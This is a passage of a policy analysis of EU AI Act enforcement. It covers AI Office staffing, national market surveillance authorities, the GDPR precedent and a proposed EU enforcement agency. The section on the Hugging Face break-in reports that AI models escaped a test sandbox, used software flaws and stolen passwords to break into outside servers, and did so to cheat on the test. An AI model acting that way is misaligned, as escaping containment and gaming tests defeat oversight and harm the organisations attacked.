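A Commission official told Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

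Other published figures differ mainly because they count different groups on different dates. In June, Virkkunen said the whole Office had more than 140 people and the safety unit more than 40. In late July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, which could refer to either the safety team or the compliance team. The total of 145 is the least useful figure for judging enforcement because it includes people who work on other things, such as innovation.

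The safety team has 38 people and the compliance team has 34, for a total of 72. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, so the two teams could have at most 110 people. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, November 2025) reported a plan to hire 53.

Both of the best-known outside demands are higher:

| | People | Share met by 72 staff | Share met by 110 staff |
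|---|---|---|---|
| Pour Demain, for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 | 160 | 45% | 69% |
| Axel Voss, for the safety and compliance units | 200 | 36% | 55% |

Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a non-profit group, judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Voss's figure is a politician's demand, made before the AI Omnibus gave the Office more work.

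The comparison is rough and probably overstates the Office's capacity. Some of the 38 new posts will go to tasks that the AI Omnibus added, such as supervising chatbots whose provider also built the underlying model, and the posts may not all go to the safety and compliance teams. The compliance team also has work beyond general-purpose models, because the Office enforces the bans on certain AI practices and the new labelling rules for some systems.

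If the 38 safety staff were divided equally among five leading developers, each developer would get seven or eight people, who would have to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control for every new model. That is far below the 100 or so technical specialists described as sufficient in the previous section. The Office can probably pursue one or two companies seriously, but it would struggle to check every leading provider's models as they come out.

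### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had escaped from a sealed test environment. The models found previously unknown software flaws and used them and stolen passwords to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). They were trying to cheat on the test. Anthropic also said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

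For the first twelve days, the Commission had no power to compel answers. After 2 August, it was unclear whether the Act covered the incident. The New York Times, in an article that Uuk summarised in October, called the break-in a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market or into service, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. A Commission official said that the AI Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could act once a model escaped and affected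 the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The exemption seems less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol than the unreleased model, because testing Sol was not pre-release testing if it was already on the EU market. Sol's status is disputed, since Euronews described the incidents as happening before the models reached the EU market, and the Commission declined to say which versions were available there.

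The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development. That requirement would make little sense if the Act ignored everything before release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission seems to have a respectable case over Sol and a much harder one over the unreleased model. A court ruling or an amendment could close this gap in the law, but more staff would not.

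Capacity may explain some of the delay. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, and the Office sent formal requests after judging those documents insufficient. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the Commission's demand on 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure. A larger team might have found the gaps in the documents sooner, though legal doubts probably slowed the Office too. Four months after the event, the Commission still lacked basic facts. According to Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, it had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU.

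The Office also depended on OpenAI to learn of the break-in. The blog post that Benifei complained about may not have been its only source, because Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. If it did, the notification may help the Commission's legal argument, because it suggests that OpenAI thought the Act might apply.

Stanciuc, again citing Bloomberg, reported that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open in December or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

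### Dialogue and pressure from Washington

Voss, an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Before the powers took effect, Touzet argued that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. SaferAI and other groups told the Commission in a letter that the regime's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases.

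According to the law firm WSGR, the AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and turns to formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. This makes sense for an office of its size, because a company's engineers can quickly explain what an outsider might need weeks to work out. Most leading developers have also signed the voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply.

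The dialogue also has some substance. In July the Office met signatories to discuss clauses that let a company consider releasing an unsafe model if its competitors start doing so. The Office told them they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

Dialogue works less well with companies that don't want to cooperate. Meta has not signed the code, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission has said that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information, which at least directs its scarce staff towards less cooperative companies. Despite her criticism, Touzet also wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

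The Commission's pace is normal. It opened proceedings against X within months of August 2023, when the Digital Services Act's main duties took effect for the largest platforms, and Christoph notes that none of its early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year. If the AI Office opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, it will have moved about as fast with fewer people.

Political will is harder to judge, partly because the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which decides whether to fine a company and also conducts the EU's trade policy. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading AI developers are American, so a large fine on one of them could easily bring another threat.

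The Google fine suggests that such threats do not always work. But the New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. It also reported that fears about Europe's own competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, so pressure from Washington only partly explains any reluctance.

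The pressure may have eased since the Democrats won the US midterm elections in November. Uuk reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI agreement, hoping that a weakened Trump would be more open to one. The FTC's own investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic should also make it harder for Washington to portray a European case against them as an attack on American business.

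## Whether national authorities can police AI systems

The AI Office oversees a few dozen model providers, while national authorities oversee almost everyone else who sells an AI system in the EU, from a start-up with a CV-sorting tool to a company that puts AI in lifts. Before a member state can enforce anything against these sellers, it has to name its authorities, write their powers and the penalties into national law, fund and staff them, and have them cooperate with authorities abroad. In mid-2026, many states had not finished naming their authorities.

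### Naming the authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance and notifying authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Marcelin reports that by March 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points covered 8 of the 27 states. That list, in *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, was a rough guide because it included Spain and Luxembourg, whose decisions were not yet final, but left out Denmark and Finland, whose laws were already in force.

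In a more careful count on 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that nine states had named both kinds of authority and twelve had partly done so. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither. Germany's law followed in July, which probably brings the number of states that have named both to at least ten.

The Commission can open an infringement procedure, which may end in court, against a state that names no authority. There is no sign yet that it has done so over the AI Act, though it has over other laws. Agence Europe reported that the Commission sent formal letters to 18 states that had not appointed anyone to run the Data Governance Act, an EU law on data sharing. In November 2026 it sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over the authorities that states had to name by December 2023 under the EU's deforestation law, according to EUbusiness'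 *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). If the Commission took as long over the AI Act, its letters would go out in the summer of 2028.

The total in the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* works out at about 74 per country. It is so high because the AI Act generally leaves AI inside a product to whichever body already checks that product, and the EU has such bodies for 38 categories of goods, including toys, lifts and fertilisers. The total therefore includes the Greek recycling agency and a regional economic inspectorate in Madeira. In some circumstances all these bodies may demand the source code of a high-risk system, but CMS doubts that most of them could interpret it. A body on the list has a legal role but may not employ anyone who has worked with AI.

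### What "adequate" means

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to have "adequate technical, financial and human resources". But what counts as adequate depends on how many high-risk systems a country has and how long each takes to examine, and nobody can know either figure accurately before the high-risk rules apply.

Governments also judge for themselves whether their authorities have enough resources. The European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a letter sent to governments in June 2025, asked them to report on their authorities' money and staff "with an assessment of their adequacy". A government that has underfunded its authority has an obvious reason to call the funding adequate. The letter also asked about particular skills, such as AI and law, only for the notifying authorities, although market surveillance authorities need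 those skills at least as much.

A better test would measure things an outsider can check, such as how many staff can evaluate an AI system themselves, how many technical posts are vacant, and how long a case takes.

Article 70 also requires independence and impartiality. Hungary has given market surveillance, which includes ordering companies to withdraw their products, to its minister for enterprise development. The minister presumably wants Hungarian companies to do well, which doesn't prove bias but makes the minister an odd choice for the role.

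### Germany's central agency and Ireland's fifteen bodies

Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline. It makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) the market surveillance authority, the contact point and the place to send complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The agency already regulates telecoms and energy networks, so it has lawyers and experience with large companies.

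According to the German government's bill, the agency would need 33.2 posts for its specialist tasks, 23 of them in the highest grade of the civil service. That staff, which would cover the EU's largest economy, is slightly smaller than the AI Office's safety team. The yearly cost would be €3.68 million for staff, €1.14 million for materials and other direct costs and €1.42 million for overheads, or about €6.2 million in all. The government expected this cost to stay the same from 2026 unless a review changed it, although the high-risk rules, which will bring much of the work, start later.

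The figure of 33.2 is best read as an estimate of the staff the agency needs, and it may not have even that many. Moraht (2026), in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, reported on 26 August that the federal government planned no further posts in the agency's services and platforms area, despite its new work under the AI Act and other digital laws, and that the gap between the staff it has and the staff it calculated it would need had become huge. An authority with a clear mandate but few inspectors is short of the staff that Article 70 requires.

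The German design is also less centralised than it looks. The KI Bundesverband, the German AI industry association, complained in its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) that the bill left authorities in each state to oversee AI used by the states' public bodies. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, asked in March for more centralisation in another area. It wanted the agency to cover AI in regulated products as well, according to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026).

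Ireland, by contrast, named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities. The minister for enterprise was the single contact point until a new National AI Office, due by August 2026, could take over that role and coordinate the authorities. The Netherlands plans a similar system with ten bodies.

Sector regulators know things that an AI agency would have to learn. A central bank understands how lenders make decisions, and a medicines regulator understands how a faulty device harms patients. CMS seems right to argue that regulating banking now requires regulating how banks use AI.

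But dividing the work among many bodies leaves each with few engineers. If Ireland had Germany's 33 posts and divided them equally among its 15 bodies, each would get about two people to cover machine learning, cybersecurity and discrimination law, and one resignation would halve the team. The bodies would also be competing for the same few recruits. A central agency can employ a specialist in each subject, though its specialists may be slow to see why a system that works well in testing goes wrong in a hospital.

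A small country would probably do best with sector inspectors who can call on one shared technical team. Ireland's new office could provide this team if it employs engineers and lends them out, much as the Alan Turing Institute proposed for the UK. If the office only convenes meetings, Ireland will have sixteen bodies and still be short of technical staff.

### The data protection precedent

The EU already relies on national authorities to enforce a major digital law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Enforcement varies widely between countries. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, report that in 2024 the German authorities issued 416 fines, the Spanish 281 and the Italian 140, while a dozen other countries each issued fewer than ten. The number of fines is a crude measure of enforcement, since one large fine, such as the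 €1.2 billion Ireland's authority imposed on Meta in 2023, may matter more than hundreds of small ones. Still, better compliance by companies in those dozen countries is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Ireland's record matters most because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority in the country of its European headquarters. For most large American platforms, that is Ireland. Critics call the Irish authority under-resourced. Max Schrems of noyb, a group that brings privacy complaints, calculates that 99.93% of complaints to the authority end without a substantive decision. Some of those complaints were probably weak or settled early, so the figure may exaggerate the problem. The authority has also never completed an inquiry into Google, which is harder to excuse.

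A lack of money partly explains the delays. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) says of digital regulators in general that resources "fall short almost everywhere". Procedure made the delays worse. The EU did not adopt rules setting time limits of 12 to 15 months for cross-border GDPR cases until 2025.

The AI Act should avoid the Irish bottleneck because it has no one-stop shop for AI systems. Suppose an Austrian company sells a discriminatory hiring system in Germany after the high-risk rules take effect. Even if Austria still has no authority, the German agency can act against the system on the German market. It must tell the Commission and the other member states, and if any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified.

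Under this arrangement, authorities in several countries may examine the same system and reach different conclusions, or each may wait for another to do the expensive work. An authority with two engineers has a strong incentive to wait. Authorities can share information and run joint investigations with the Commission, but at least one of them needs enough staff to lead a case.

Most countries had data protection authorities long before the GDPR, but several have yet to name an AI authority. AI cases may also require someone to test the system, whereas data protection cases can often be decided on documents and legal argument. GDPR enforcement has been uneven even with experienced regulators, so enforcement of the AI Act will probably be worse in its first years.

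### Whether the delay helps

The AI Omnibus has given national authorities more time by postponing the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also moved some of their work to the AI Office in Brussels, which now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, because a small country does not have to supervise Google's Gemini itself.

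The authorities already have rules to enforce, however. Since 2 August 2026 they have shared responsibility with the AI Office for enforcing bans on practices such as harmful manipulation and unfair social scoring, as well as duties to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a machine. On 2 December the Act also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. In a country without an authority, these rules still apply to companies, but no national body can fine them under the Act. The European Commission acknowledged in July that enforcement would depend partly on member states naming their authorities and giving them adequate resources.

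The case for postponing the high-risk rules was decent. The European Commission's reasons for proposing it included missing technical standards and delays in naming national authorities and the bodies that assess high-risk systems. Without standards, an inspector has little to measure a system against, and early decisions would have been easy to challenge in court. An authority that already exists can use the extra months to recruit staff and train them on the bans and labelling rules.

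The states' own lateness became a reason to relieve them of the work. A finance ministry has little incentive to pay for inspectors whose main task starts in late 2027, especially when the EU has already moved the date once. The deforestation law is a discouraging example, because the EU postponed it twice and four states still had not properly named their authorities in November 2026. The German government did not plan more posts for the Federal Network Agency's digital work, even after a new law and a sixteen-month delay.

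The delay will probably help countries that have already set up an authority and do little for the rest. The Commission could restore some of the pressure with little effort by opening infringement cases now and publishing the number of technical staff at each authority. Waiting until the high-risk rules apply would be a mistake, because a new authority needs at least several months to hire anyone.

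### A European agency or local authorities

Zenner and Koomen want to take much digital enforcement away from the Commission and national authorities. They count 171 EU digital laws and 315 bodies that carry them out. They propose converting HaDEA, an EU agency that runs health and digital spending programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency under the EU's 2028–2034 budget. The agency's own board would decide on fines, so a foreign government would have less to gain by threatening the Commission. Fees from the companies it supervised would pay part of the cost.

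The agency would have 450 to 500 staff, based on ten people for each supervised company in each field of work. About 140 would cover general-purpose models and data processing at some 10 to 14 companies. Roughly 350 of the total would come from the Commission's enforcement teams, counting both existing staff and planned posts. The proposal also has a political connection, since Zenner is head of office to Axel Voss, who has called for a much larger AI Office.

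The best capacity argument for an agency is scale. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) cites a study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries that found larger agencies tended to do better-regarded work. That may be because governments give more money to agencies that already perform well, but scale plausibly matters for AI, where one regulator needs several rare specialists. Bruegel nevertheless recommended an independent agency only for the Digital Services Act and thought one currently unsuitable for the AI Act.

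Zenner and Koomen's agency would also leave much of the national problem unsolved. It would start with 20 to 24 large companies, and national authorities would keep domestic cases. Portugal, for example, would still be responsible for a hiring tool sold only there and would need staff who understood it. The proposal does more to protect the Commission's cases from politics than to help national authorities hire engineers. EU legislators have time to consider it, because the AI Act requires the Commission to review the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028 and the need for an EU agency by August 2029.

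Much high-risk AI is local. A school's exam-marking software or an employer's shortlisting tool operates in the local language and under national education or employment law, and an inspector may have to visit the people who use it. A national authority can also act when others hesitate, as Italy's data protection authority did in 2023 with its emergency order against ChatGPT. Governments also have less public-spirited reasons for keeping control. Zenner and Koomen say that Ireland has guarded its role as host to most of the American platforms.

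Of the work regulators do, testing gains least from being local, since a technical test of a hiring system needs much the same skills in Tallinn as in Lisbon. The EU could fund a shared team of engineers with its own computing power and leave complaints, site visits and fines to national authorities. The AI Act's scientific panel already advises those authorities on request, but its part-time experts cannot run tests for 27 countries. A shared testing team would probably help the weaker authorities more than a new agency to oversee the largest companies.
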